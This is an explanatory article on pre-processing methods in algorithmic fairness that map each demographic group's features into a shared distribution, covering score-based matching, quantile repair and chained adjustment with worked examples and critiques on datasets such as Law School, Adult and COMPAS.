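# Mapping each group's features into a shared feature space before classification to reduce group disparities

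## Why scores differ between groups and what a shared feature space is

A classifier is a computer program that predicts a yes-or-no fact about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay, from other facts already on record. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use classifiers, which often rate one demographic group lower than another. One family of remedies from algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning that studies these disparities, changes the data that go into the classifier. The designer chooses a separate rule for rewriting each group's data so that the groups look statistically alike afterwards. The common distribution that results is called the shared feature space, or in some papers the canonical domain.

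### Features, scores and cut-offs

One example is the Law School dataset, a common test for fairness methods, which the Law School Admission Council collected from 163 US law schools in 1991. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (Lazri, Brugere and colleagues, 2023) uses it alongside two other benchmarks. For each student, the dataset lists features, or recorded characteristics, such as admission test result, undergraduate grades, family income and law school tier. It also lists whether the student passed the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass.

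Training fits a rule that turns a student's features into a score between 0 and 1, with the aim of giving higher scores to students who are more likely to pass. Somebody then picks a cut-off, and the classifier predicts that everyone who scores above it will pass. A lender does the same when it approves every applicant above a certain credit score.

Here, a group is a set of people who share a value of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. In the Law School data, 16,114 of 17,491 white students passed, a base rate of 92%, compared with 2,391 of 3,307 non-white students, or 72%. A model that learns to predict the outcome from such records will tend to score white students higher.

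Accuracy is a poor measure of the scores' quality. About 89% of the students passed, so predicting a pass for everyone is right 89% of the time without separating students who pass from those who fail. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (a student who passed) scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In tests by Lazri and colleagues, logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features, had an accuracy of 89.7%, barely better than predicting a pass for everyone, but an AUC of 0.87.

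### Measuring the gap

Demographic parity holds when equal shares of each group receive the positive decision. Whether it holds can depend on the cut-off, as a loan example from the same paper shows. Two women, Alice and Barbara, score 0.50 and 0.25, and two men, Carl and Dan, score 0.75 and 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.2, everyone gets a loan and parity holds. With a cut-off of 0.6, only Carl gets one, so half the men and none of the women receive loans. Chen and Wu (2020) started from this sensitivity in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* and sought fairness at every cut-off at once. Demographic parity at every cut-off, its threshold-invariant form, is equivalent to the groups having the same score distribution.

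The score gap measures how far a classifier falls short of it. Write S for the score and t for the cut-off:

$$\text{score gap} = \int_0^1 \big|\,P(S > t \mid \text{group A}) - P(S > t \mid \text{group B})\,\big|\,dt$$

The gap is the absolute difference between the shares of the two groups that score above a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. For the four loan applicants, the difference is 0.5 for cut-offs between 0.25 and 0.75 and zero elsewhere, so the gap is 0.25.

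Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, proved that this average equals the smallest average distance one group's scores must move to match the other group's distribution. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes the same quantity as a standard metric, calling it the "area between CDF curves". Comparing the groups' average scores can miss differences between the distributions. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0 and half scores 1, the average scores are equal but the distance between the distributions is 0.5.

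Lazri and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each of the Law School, Adult and COMPAS datasets. Adult contains US census records and is used to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, with men and women as the groups. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is used to predict reoffending, with black and white defendants as the groups. The score gap was between 0.15 and 0.20 in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was a support vector machine on Law School, which had a gap of 0.047 but about the same AUC as the other models. Its accuracy exactly matched that of predicting that everyone passes, which suggests that its scores lay in a narrow band above 0.5. The score gap is a distance on the 0-to-1 scale, so dividing every score by ten would cut it to a tenth without changing anyone's rank. A small gap is therefore weak evidence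 of equal treatment unless one also knows how widely the scores spread.

Equalized odds instead compares people who have the same actual outcome. Among those who will pass, the classifier must predict a pass for equal shares of each group (equal true-positive rates), and likewise among those who will fail (equal false-positive rates). This conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ. Suppose a classifier predicts a pass for 90% of eventual passers and 30% of eventual failers in both groups. With base rates of 92% and 72%, it predicts a pass for about 85% of white students and 73% of non-white students. Under equalized odds, this 12-point difference disappears only if the base rates become equal or the classifier stops distinguishing passers from failers.

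### Why deleting the group column does not help

Scores can differ between groups even when the classifier is not given the group, because other features carry the same information. The gaps of 0.15 to 0.20 above come from models that never received the protected characteristic. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives geographic location as a typical stand-in.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much group information remains in the other features by training a second classifier to predict the group from them. Its AUC was 0.93 for sex on Adult, where columns for marital status and family relationship stay in the data, and 0.98 for race on a crime dataset. On COMPAS the AUC for race was only 0.69, yet the score gap there is still about 0.15. Group information also remains inside trained models. Parikh, Petersen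 and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained models without the group as an input and then predicted the group from the models' internal representations. The AUC was 0.93 on a version of Adult with an enlarged difference in base rates and 0.98 on chest X-rays.

Johndrow and Lum (2017) state in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* that a rule that ignores the group is guaranteed to produce predictions independent of the group only if the features are also independent of it. In the Broward County records, all six of their features (age, sex, adult prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges) depended on race. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, without using race. It still assigned black defendants far more re-arrest probabilities above one half. Among people who were not re-arrested, it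 wrongly flagged 24% of black defendants, 13% of white defendants and 12% of Hispanic defendants.

One could also delete every feature that correlates strongly with the group, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls "suppression". When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies for the group one at a time, biased training labels did less damage to the disadvantaged group. But deleting a feature also removes whatever it adds to the prediction. The number of prior offences, for example, correlates with race and also helps to predict re-arrest, and deletion cannot separate the two. A map that keeps the feature and changes its values may be able to.

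### Where the map acts

Designers can intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the data, in-processing changes the training procedure (typically by adding a penalty for unequal scores), and post-processing changes the trained model's outputs, for example with a separate cut-off for each group. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review by Hort and colleagues that counted 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing.

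In its basic form, feature mapping is a pre-processing step, and much of its appeal is organisational. Lazri and colleagues describe lenders whose model builders are not allowed to see protected characteristics, although a separate compliance team is. The compliance team could transform the records before giving them to the model builders. Johndrow and Lum point out that the holder of the data could also release one adjusted dataset to several organisations, and their predictions would be independent of race whatever model each built.

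Let X be a person's features and s the person's group. Each group has its own map T_s, which replaces X with T_s(X). *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) requires the mapped features to have the same distribution in every group. The joint distribution of all the features must match, because two groups can match on each feature separately and still differ in how the features are related. The requirement doesn't determine which common distribution to use. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025), for instance, maps each group's distribution to the barycentre, the distribution closest on average to all the groups' distributions.

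If the mapped features T_s(X) have the same distribution in every group, then so do the scores of any classifier that receives only those features. The same share of each group therefore lies above any cut-off. If only one classifier will be used, this requirement is stronger than necessary, because it is enough for that classifier's scores to have the same distribution in every group. Parikh and colleagues also give the corresponding condition for equalized odds, which is that the mapped features have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome.

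### A toy example

In a simple example, two groups of equal size have a single feature x. In group A, x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and in group B, any value from 1 to 2. The classifier's score is x/2, so group A scores between 0 and 0.5 and group B between 0.5 and 1. Hiding the group label does not help, because anyone with x above 1 belongs to B.

At a cut-off t below 0.5, all of group B and a share 1 − 2t of group A score above the cut-off, so the difference between the groups is 2t. At a cut-off above 0.5, a share 2 − 2t of group B and nobody in group A score above it, so the difference is 2 − 2t. The difference therefore rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at t = 1. Its average over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 is the score gap, 0.5.

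Most ways of building maps use two functions. A group's distribution function F gives the share of the group at or below a value, so F_A(x) = x for group A and F_B(x) = x − 1 for group B. The quantile function does the reverse and gives the value for a share. The 0.3 quantile is the value with 30% of the group at or below it, which is 0.3 in group A and 1.3 in group B. The scores at these values are 0.15 and 0.65, a difference of 0.5. The difference is the same at every quantile, so averaging over quantiles gives the score gap again, in line with the result of Jiang and colleagues.

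Leaving group A alone and subtracting 1 from every x in group B makes both groups uniform on 0 to 1, so the gap is zero. Mapping group B with 2 − x also closes the gap, but it reverses the order of everyone in group B and puts its strongest candidate last. Replacing every x in both groups with 0.5 closes the gap too, but it lowers the AUC to that of random guessing. A map must therefore both close the gap and keep the information that predicts the outcome. Keeping that information includes within-group fairness, which requires a correction to leave score differences between members of the same group nearly unchanged. In the loan example, lowering Carl from 0.75 to 0.25 gives the men the same scores as the women, but it ranks him below Dan, whose application was weaker. Giving Carl 0.50 and Dan 0.25 closes the gap equally well and keeps their order.

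Subtracting 1 from x in group B preserves the order within each group, but whether it is harmless depends on what x means. If the true chance of the outcome is x/2, the base rates are 25% in A and 75% in B, and the map gives the same value to a person in A whose chance is 25% and a person in B whose chance is 75%. If the chance instead depends only on a person's place within the group, and x overstates everyone in B by 1, the map corrects a measurement error and the predictions improve.

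Real cases lie between these, and researchers interpret them differently. Johndrow and Lum take the second view of their Broward County data. They cite evidence that police arrest black drug users at several times the rate of white ones, although the two populations use drugs about equally, and they conclude that, without better evidence, one should treat risk as independent of race. Adjusting the features lowered AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71, though this was measured against re-arrest, which by their own argument is a biased measure. Parikh and colleagues consider medicine, where base rates can differ for biological reasons, and their extreme case is breast cancer. A map that gave men and women the same distribution of breast cancer scores would have to overstate the risk for men, understate it for women, or both.

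## Matching each group to the whole population through its scores

Several maps close the score gap in the toy example, so a designer needs a rule for choosing one. Lazri and colleagues (journal version 2024) base the choice on the scores of an ordinary classifier. They rank the members of each group by score and give each person the features of somebody who holds the same rank in the whole population, meaning all groups pooled together. This pooled population supplies the shared feature space.

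### Pairing people by score

The method has three phases. In the first, the designer trains a classifier, called the baseline model, on the pooled training data, with no fairness penalty and without the protected characteristic as a feature. The baseline can be any model that computes a number for each person, which a standard function then converts to a score between 0 and 1. Lazri and colleagues used logistic regression, a small neural network and a support vector machine. The baseline model stays fixed after this phase and later scores the mapped records too.

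In the second phase the designer splits the training records by group and compares each group's histogram of baseline scores with the population's. Histogram specification, a technique from image processing that adjusts the pixel values of a picture until their histogram has a chosen shape, then moves each group's scores onto the population's histogram. If F_g is the group's distribution function and F_pop the population's, a score s becomes

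$$\hat{s} = F_{\text{pop}}^{-1}\big(F_g(s)\big)$$

A non-white law student at the 30% mark among non-white students receives the score at the 30% mark among all students.

These matched scores already have nearly the same distribution in every group, but the aim is to change features. The designer therefore pairs each person with the member of the population whose baseline score is closest to the person's matched score. Lazri and colleagues call such a pair a feature correspondence. Formally, a group member with matched score a corresponds to a population member with baseline score b if |a − b| ≤ |a − c| for every other population score c. The population member in the pair, here called the partner, can come from any group, including the person's own.

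In the toy example, x runs from 0 to 1 in group A and from 1 to 2 in group B, and the score x/2 runs evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. A member of A at x = 0.2 scores 0.1, which is the 20th percentile of A. The population's 20th percentile is a score of 0.2, so this member is matched to the person with that baseline score, who has x = 0.4. A member of B at x = 1.2 is also at the 20th percentile of their group, so they are matched to x = 0.4 too. The map for A turns x into 2x, and the map for B turns x into 2(x − 1). After mapping, both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 2, their scores cover 0 to 1, and the score gap is zero.

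The two groups in this example are the same size, so their scores move equally far. The median member of A rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the median member of B falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If B were three times as large as A, the population's median score would be about 0.67. The median of A would then rise by 0.42, and the median of B would fall by only 0.08. The Law School data are similarly unbalanced, because 84% of the students are white. White students' scores barely need to move, and nearly all the change is in non-white students' scores.

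### Mapping a new person

The pairs cover only people in the training data. For a new applicant, the designer finds the ten members of the applicant's group in the training data whose features are closest, and averages the features of their ten partners. Closer neighbours count for more. If d₁ to d₁₀ are the distances to the neighbours and p₁ to p₁₀ are the partners' features, the group-specific map is

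$$T_g(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{10} w_n\, p_n, \qquad w_n = \frac{1/d_n}{\sum_{l=1}^{10} 1/d_l}$$

The baseline model then scores T_g(x), and a user applies whatever cut-off they like.

Suppose a new member of A has x = 0.53, and we use three neighbours to keep the arithmetic short. The neighbours are at 0.50, 0.52 and 0.56, at distances of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.03. The inverse distances are 33.3, 100 and 33.3, so the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The neighbours' partners are at 1.00, 1.04 and 1.12, so the mapped value is 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 1.04 + 0.2 × 1.12 = 1.048. The exact map 2x would give 1.06. The small error arises because the weighted average of the neighbours is 0.524, not 0.53.

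These weights are computed from the distances alone, without training, so the method has no penalty strength to tune, unlike methods that add a fairness term to the training procedure. Lazri and colleagues describe it as free of hyperparameters, the settings a designer picks by hand, though the number of neighbours is one such setting, which they fixed at ten in every experiment. With one neighbour, the applicant at 0.53 would receive 1.04. The method also has no setting for correcting only part of the gap.

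A feature recorded in dollars, such as capital gains in the Adult data, far outweighs one recorded in years in the distance calculation unless the designer rescales them. Categorical features are also awkward to average. Lazri and colleagues turn each category into a column of zeros and ones, so an average over ten partners can produce an applicant who is 0.6 married and 0.4 divorced. The baseline model can score such a record but was not trained on any like it.

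### Finding the neighbours

To find the ten neighbours quickly, the designer stores each group's training records in a k-d tree. The tree splits the records in two with a flat boundary, then keeps splitting each part until each record has its own compartment. A search starts in the applicant's compartment and then checks only other compartments that could contain a closer record.

Lazri and colleagues also considered the Delaunay triangulation, which joins the training records into a mesh of triangles, or their equivalents in more dimensions. A new applicant falls inside one triangle and receives a weighted average of the partners of the triangle's corners. With a single feature, the corners are the neighbours on either side. For the applicant at 0.53, these are 0.52 and 0.56, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The result is exactly 1.06, so the mesh is more accurate in this example than the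 three nearest neighbours. On COMPAS the two performed about equally well.

Computing time decided the choice between the mesh and the k-d tree. The time needed to build the mesh grows as a power of the number of records, and that power rises with the number of features. The time needed to build a k-d tree grows in proportion to the number of features and slightly faster than in proportion to the number of records. The table gives the building times on a laptop.

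| Dataset and group | People in the group | k-d tree | Delaunay triangulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men | 30,527 | 16.12 s | unfinished after 12 hours |
| Adult, women | 14,695 | 4.78 s | unfinished after 12 hours |
| COMPAS, white | 2,103 | 0.05 s | 173 s |
| COMPAS, black | 3,175 | 0.10 s | 905 s |
| Law School, white | 17,491 | 1.07 s | unfinished after 12 hours |
| Law School, non-white | 3,307 | 0.16 s | unfinished after 12 hours |

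Lazri and colleagues attribute the unfinished runs to the larger number of records in Adult and Law School. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the non-white group in Law School is about the same size as the black group in COMPAS. The number of features probably matters more. Law School has ten and COMPAS has seven, and encoding categories as extra columns increases both counts. The times also cover only building the structures. With many dimensions, a k-d tree search has to check a large share of the records, although even a full scan of 30,000 records takes little time.

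### What the feature map adds to adjusting the scores

The matching step already equalises the scores, so one could stop there. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) uses this shortcut as a simple benchmark. The procedure finds the rank of a person's existing prediction within their group and replaces it with the prediction at the same rank in the population. It needs no partners, neighbours or trees. On the toy data it gives the same scores as the feature map, and it has no interpolation error.

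The main argument for mapping features is therefore that it divides the work between the compliance team and the model builders. Lazri and colleagues object that adjusting scores requires knowing each applicant's group when the decision model runs, which the law sometimes forbids. But somebody also has to know each new applicant's group when using a feature map, in order to choose the right tree.

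A compliance team also cannot work independently of the model builders, because the pairs come from the baseline model's scores. If the builders replace the model, the team has to pair everyone again.

Another drawback of the pairing is that, in the training data, a person's group and score are the only things about them that affect their partner. Two non-white students with the same score receive the same partner, even if one has excellent grades and a poor admission test result and the other the reverse. Mapped records therefore contain little about an individual beyond the baseline score, and would be a poor basis for predicting other outcomes, such as first-year grades. Johndrow and Lum's idea of releasing one adjusted dataset to several organisations would not work well with this map, although it works with maps that adjust each feature separately.

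### Defining and measuring within-group fairness

Histogram specification never reverses the order of two scores from the same group, since a higher rank in the group always leads to an equal or higher score in the population. Lazri and colleagues base a fairness requirement on this property. They start from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions. They argue that the most accurate scores are the fairest for comparing members of one group, and they use the baseline model's scores as the standard.

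Let R(i) be person i's baseline score and Q(i) the score after the correction. Within-group fairness holds if, for every two people i and j in the same group,

$$\big|\,[Q(j) - Q(i)] - [R(j) - R(i)]\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

The difference between the two people's scores, including its sign, may change by no more than a tolerance ε that the user picks. The accompanying measure is the share of same-group pairs that break this rule:

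$$\Delta_{WGF} = \frac{\text{number of same-group pairs whose difference changes by more than } \varepsilon}{\text{number of same-group pairs}}$$

In the loan example, lowering Carl's score from 0.75 to 0.25 changes the difference between his score and Dan's from 0.25 to −0.25, a change of 0.5. Alice and Barbara keep their scores, so one of the two same-sex pairs breaks the rule at any tolerance below 0.5, and the measure is 50%. If Carl instead gets 0.50 and Dan gets 0.25, neither pair's difference changes, and the measure is zero.

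### Keeping the order while doubling the distances

Under Lazri and colleagues' map, the toy data satisfy the score-gap requirement perfectly and everyone keeps their place within the group. The definition still fails, because the map doubles the score difference between every two members of the same group. For example, two members of A at x = 0.2 and x = 0.6 have baseline scores of 0.1 and 0.3. After the map they score 0.2 and 0.6, so the difference between them grows from 0.2 to 0.4.

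With a tolerance of 0.1, the 64% of pairs whose baseline scores differ by more than 0.1 all break the rule. In their experiments, Lazri and colleagues average the measure over all tolerances from 0 to 0.5. This average is twice the mean change as long as no difference changes by more than 0.5. Here it is one third, which is high for a correction that doesn't reverse any pair.

The choice of target causes the stretching. The population contains both groups, so its scores vary between groups as well as within them, and each group has to stretch to cover that range. The further apart the groups start, the more they stretch. Subtracting 1 from x in group B closes the gap without stretching, as does moving both groups to their barycentre, which here covers 0.5 to 1.5. Lazri and colleagues acknowledge that equal score distributions and within-group fairness can conflict, but expect no conflict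 where the baseline model has no large gap.

The formula also allows some reversals. If two people score 0.50 and 0.52 and the correction swaps their scores, the signed difference changes by only 0.04, which is within a tolerance of 0.1. Lazri and colleagues say their definition preserves both order and distance, but with any positive tolerance, close pairs can change places.

Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-group fairness*, define within-group fairness by order alone, so the corrected scores must rank the members of each group as an unconstrained model does. They measure this by the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group keep their order, which is 1 for the toy map. Their version for yes-or-no decisions allows the correction to change decisions in only one direction within each group, either from rejection to acceptance or the reverse. At a cut-off of 0.5, the baseline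 model accepts everyone in B and nobody in A, while the toy map leads to acceptance for half of each group. The condition holds because the only changes are from rejection to acceptance in A and from acceptance to rejection in B.

Rosenblatt and Witter likewise require only that relative order within a group be preserved. They drew 40 black men from a law school dataset and compared how each man's rank changed under different methods. Their rank-matching procedure kept the order of the unconstrained model. Three methods designed for counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's prediction to stay the same if only their group had been different, changed the order heavily. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a person's probability of the outcome as the standard instead of a model's earlier ranking. In each group, everyone who receives the positive decision must have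 a higher probability than everyone who does not.

The appropriate version depends on how an institution uses the scores. A lender that approves everyone above a cut-off needs only the order of applicants within each group, which stretching preserves. A lender that sets interest rates from the scores also has reason to preserve the distances between them, since doubling the difference between two applicants' scores could double the difference in what they pay.

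Group size also affects Lazri and colleagues' measure, because it pools the pairs from all groups and the number of pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size. The Law School data has about 153 million pairs of white students and 5.5 million pairs of non-white students, so a correction could break the rule for every pair of non-white students and still have a violation rate of only 3.5%. This is a serious weakness when the smaller group's scores move most. Kim and colleagues avoid it by computing their measure separately for each group.

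### Order among new applicants

Lazri and colleagues' abstract describes the map as guaranteeing within-group fairness, as does the abstract of Lazri's dissertation, *Analyzing and Enhancing Algorithmic Fairness in Social Systems and Data-Restricted Applications*. In the body of the paper, they write only that the order "should" survive. The weaker wording is right, because the argument about ranks covers matched scores in the training data, and the averaging for new people can change that order.

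Suppose, for example, that the closest training members of A are again at 0.50, 0.52 and 0.56, with nobody else between 0.42 and 0.50. A new applicant at 0.49 has distances of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 and receives a mapped value of 1.021. Another at 0.505 has distances of 0.005, 0.015 and 0.055 and receives 1.017, so the weaker applicant now scores higher. All three neighbours of the applicant at 0.49 are above it and raise its average, while the applicant at 0.505 is so close to the neighbour at 0.50 that this neighbour's partner dominates the average.

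With thousands of records and a single feature, these gaps would be tiny and the reversals trivial. But records with ten or more features are much sparser, and applicants at the edge of a group often have neighbours mostly on one side. The reversals matter to applicants near a cut-off, but the fairness measure misses many of them because of its tolerance.

### Errors in the baseline ranking

A map that perfectly preserves the baseline model's ranking also preserves any errors in that ranking. The model could rank the members of one group badly while performing well overall.

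Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, show that this can happen even to a calibrated classifier, one whose scores match the actual frequencies. If such a classifier gives people a score of 0.6, then 60% of them are in fact qualified. That still leaves room for errors inside groups, as an example with two scores illustrates:

| | Share of A among people with this score | Qualified in A | Qualified in B | Qualified overall |
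|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.4 | 90% | 35% | 85% | 40% |
| Score 0.6 | 40% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The scores are correct for the population as a whole, but within each group, people with the lower score are more likely to be qualified. A cut-off of 0.5 rejects members of A who have a 35% chance of being qualified and accepts members of A who have a 30% chance. The overall share of qualified people rises with the score only because B, whose members are more often qualified, makes up a larger share of the people who score 0.6.

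Lazri and colleagues' map would preserve this mistake, and their measure would not detect it because it compares the corrected scores with the same faulty baseline. Okati and colleagues propose merging score levels until, in every group, a higher score never means a lower chance of being qualified. Finding the merging that keeps the most levels is computationally intractable in general, but an efficient algorithm exists if only neighbouring levels may merge. In simulated screening with US Census survey data, they found that members of minority groups could face a significant risk of this unfairness, and that removing it often had little downside.

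A designer could apply that remedy to the baseline model before pairing people, but merging gives many people the same score, and a map based on scores has to move them all together. The coarser the scores, the less closely a group's histogram can match the population's.

Bias in the data can also distort the order within a group. Kim and colleagues state that their approach assumes no historical bias among members of the same group, an assumption they call "not too absurd" but leave for further debate. It is easy to doubt for COMPAS and Law School, where Lazri and colleagues treat race as the only source of group bias although both datasets also list sex. If the baseline model underrates women, the map for each race preserves that error, and preserving it raises the map's score on the within-group measure.

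The method allows finer groups, such as one for each combination of race and sex, as long as nobody belongs to more than one. Finer groups have fewer records each, so neighbours within a group are further apart and the averages are less accurate.

### Near scores and near features

Lazri and colleagues state that their method requires people with similar scores to have similar features, at least approximately. Most models give similar scores to people with similar features, but the reverse is much harder to satisfy because many different records can produce the same score. For example, if a model averages a student's test result and grades, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a student with 0.9 and 0.3 gets the same score of 0.6 as a student with 0.3 and 0.9.

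The condition matters because the method averages partners' records. Two neighbours in a group have similar records and therefore similar matched scores, but their partners are chosen by score alone and may have records very different from each other. The average can then be unlike anyone in the population.

How much harm the unrealistic features cause depends on the baseline model. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum, so the score of an average record always lies between the lowest and highest scores of the records averaged. The partners' scores are close together and the new applicant's score falls among them, so the unrealistic features do not harm it.

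A neural network lacks this protection. Suppose it has learned to score a student by the better of the two results. If one partner has results of 0.9 and 0.3 and the other has 0.3 and 0.9, both score 0.9. The new applicant, whose results are the average of theirs, has 0.6 on each and scores 0.6, a third less than either partner.

Lazri and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may fail in general and say they are looking for better ways to pair people. They state that it holds well in Adult, COMPAS and Law School but report no measurement of it. The results support this claim indirectly. The neural network's score gap fell to 0.021 or less on all three datasets, so averaging evidently did not reopen the gap there, and the average loss of AUC across the three models was between 0.02 and 0.05. However, a small gap is weak evidence about individuals, because errors that raise some people's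 scores and lower others' can cancel out in the group's distribution.

The designer can check the condition by measuring the distances between the features of the ten partners behind each new applicant. If the partners are much further apart than ten people with similar records normally would be, the condition has failed for that applicant.

### Keeping the training records

Each new applicant's mapped features come from the partners of ten real people, so whoever applies the map has to keep the whole training dataset, in the trees and in the list of pairs. Lazri and colleagues consider this a limitation and suggest learning a more compact map during training. They also mention the map's interpretability as an advantage. An auditor can look up the ten neighbours, their partners and the weights behind any applicant's mapped record, which would be harder with a compact learned map.

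Storing records raises practical questions in lending or criminal justice, where the records are sensitive. Deleting one person's record changes the mapped features of every later applicant who would have had that person as a neighbour, or whose neighbours had that person as a partner. Images would need even more storage because each one contains thousands of pixel values, so Lazri and colleagues propose applying the map to the shorter list of numbers that a network's intermediate layers compute from an image.

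The stored histograms also go out of date if the applicants change after training, for example because more women apply. Equal ranks in the old data then no longer mean equal scores in the new data, and the designer has to match the groups again with recent records.

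## Matching feature distributions by quantiles and optimal transport

Unlike Lazri and colleagues' map, a map that equalises feature distributions across groups needs no baseline model or scores. The data holder can apply it once, before anyone has chosen a model or even an outcome to predict.

### Repairing one feature at a time

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) describes a process called repair, which is meant to produce datasets from which nobody can predict a person's group. Total repair removes all the information the features carry about the group, and partial repair removes some of it.

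Their method takes one numerical feature at a time. It finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and gives the person the median of those values. If F_s is the distribution function of group s, a value x becomes

$$\tilde{x} = F_M^{-1}\big(F_s(x)\big), \qquad F_M^{-1}(u) = \operatorname*{median}_{s}\; F_s^{-1}(u)$$

The repair does not change the recorded outcomes. Feldman and colleagues illustrate the repair with invented admission test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's original average, so both receive 625.

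In the toy example, the value at rank u is u in group A and 1 + u in group B. Their midpoint is u + 0.5, so the map adds 0.5 to every value in A and subtracts 0.5 from every value in B. This closes the score gap without changing the differences between members of the same group, whereas Lazri and colleagues' map doubled those differences.

The mapping preserves distances within each group here because the two groups have the same spread. In the test-score example, where the spreads differ, two men who were 20 points apart end up 30 points apart, and two women who were 20 points apart end up 15 points apart. In general, the mapping preserves only the order within each group.

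A cut-off on a repaired feature is the same as a separate cut-off for each group on the original feature. Requiring a repaired score of 550, one standard deviation above the common average, means requiring 450 from men and 650 from women. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) use this equivalence to make repaired data readable. Using Swiss administrative records, they build a short decision tree on within-group ranks to assign unemployed people to support programmes. They then translate each threshold back into the original units, which gives one tree per group. Caseworkers can read these trees, but the trees also make the different treatment of the groups explicit.

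Feldman and colleagues had to make compromises to apply the method to real records. The size of the smallest group sets the number of quantile buckets, and everyone in a bucket receives the same value. In the Law School data, that would mean 3,307 buckets with about five white students in each, who would become indistinguishable on the transformed feature. The procedure also needs values that can be ranked, so they dropped categories without a natural order.

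### When matched features still reveal the group

Quantile repair does not change how features relate to each other. Suppose a test result and a grade are both spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each of two groups. In group A, a student's grade always equals their test result, while in group B it is always 1 minus the test result. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so quantile repair changes nothing, but anyone who sees both numbers can still tell the groups apart.

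The score gap can also remain. If the score is the average of the two numbers, it is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and equals 0.5 for everyone in group B. At a cut-off of 0.6, 40% of group A and nobody in group B pass. The score gap is 0.25, larger than the gaps Lazri and colleagues found on their three benchmarks.

Johndrow and Lum simulated a less extreme case with 10,000 people in two groups. The first feature was roughly bell-shaped and averaged one unit higher in group 1 than in group 0. The second was a count whose expected value rose with each unit of the first feature, by 82% in group 1 but only 11% in group 0. They repaired each feature separately and fitted a linear regression to predict the outcome. The predictions for the two groups came closer together, but those for group 1 still had a much longer upper tail, because members of group 1 who were high on one feature tended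 to be high on the other, and the two features' effects on the prediction added up.

### Adjusting features in a chain

Johndrow and Lum's remedy is to adjust the features in sequence. The first feature goes through the ordinary quantile map. For the second, the designer ranks each person among members of the same group who also have the same adjusted first feature. The third feature is ranked among people who match on the group and on both adjusted features, and so on:

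$$\tilde{x}_j = F_j^{-1}\big(F_{j \mid s,\, \tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_{j-1}}(x_j)\big)$$

Here F_j is the distribution of feature j in the whole population. Such a rank is spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the person's group and earlier adjusted features. Each adjusted feature is therefore independent of the group and of the earlier adjusted features, so the whole adjusted record is independent of the group. In the simulation, the predictions for the two groups became nearly identical.

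In the example of the test result and the grade, the first step leaves the test result unchanged. At the second step, everyone in group A with a test result of 0.9 has the same grade, so the method breaks the tie at random. The adjusted grade becomes pure noise in both groups. Because the test result already determined the grade within each group, the noise removes only information about group membership.

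The chain makes the adjusted features independent of one another, so it also removes relationships between them that have nothing to do with the group. Each feature after the first therefore takes on a new meaning. In the Broward County data, the adjusted number of prior offences measures how a person's number of priors compares with that of people of the same race and the same adjusted age. The order of the features is arbitrary in theory, but it determines which feature keeps its plain meaning and which is adjusted for all the others.

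Features with few distinct values need the random draws too. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B have no prior offences, and that the groups are equally large. A fixed rule that treats every "none" alike within a group cannot bring both shares to 50%. Johndrow and Lum instead give each person in A with no priors a random rank between 0 and 0.6. Ranks up to 0.5 become "none" and the rest become "some". One in six of the people in A with no priors gets a prior offence in the adjusted data, and one in six of the people in B with priors loses them. Both shares are then 50%, but chance decides which individuals change. Johndrow and Lum generated several adjusted datasets with fresh draws, which reduces the influence of any single one.

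Johndrow and Lum suggest using the whole population's distribution of each feature as the common target, so that other researchers who use the adjusted data still see the original overall distribution. On the toy data, this target gives the stretched map of the previous section, 2x for group A. They point out that the choice of target makes no difference to a random forest trained on the adjusted data, because its trees use only the order of the values.

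The conditional distributions are hard to estimate because few people share a group and several exact feature values. Johndrow and Lum fitted a regression model for each step of the chain, starting with age and the number of priors, which have the most complicated distributions, and ending with sex. The less accurate these models are, the more the adjusted features can still depend on race. Bearth and colleagues decided against the chain for their Swiss data because such distributions are "very hard to estimate in practice" without strong assumptions. They instead adjusted each feature separately and accepted that combinations of features could still depend on the protected characteristics.

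### Transport distance and the barycentre

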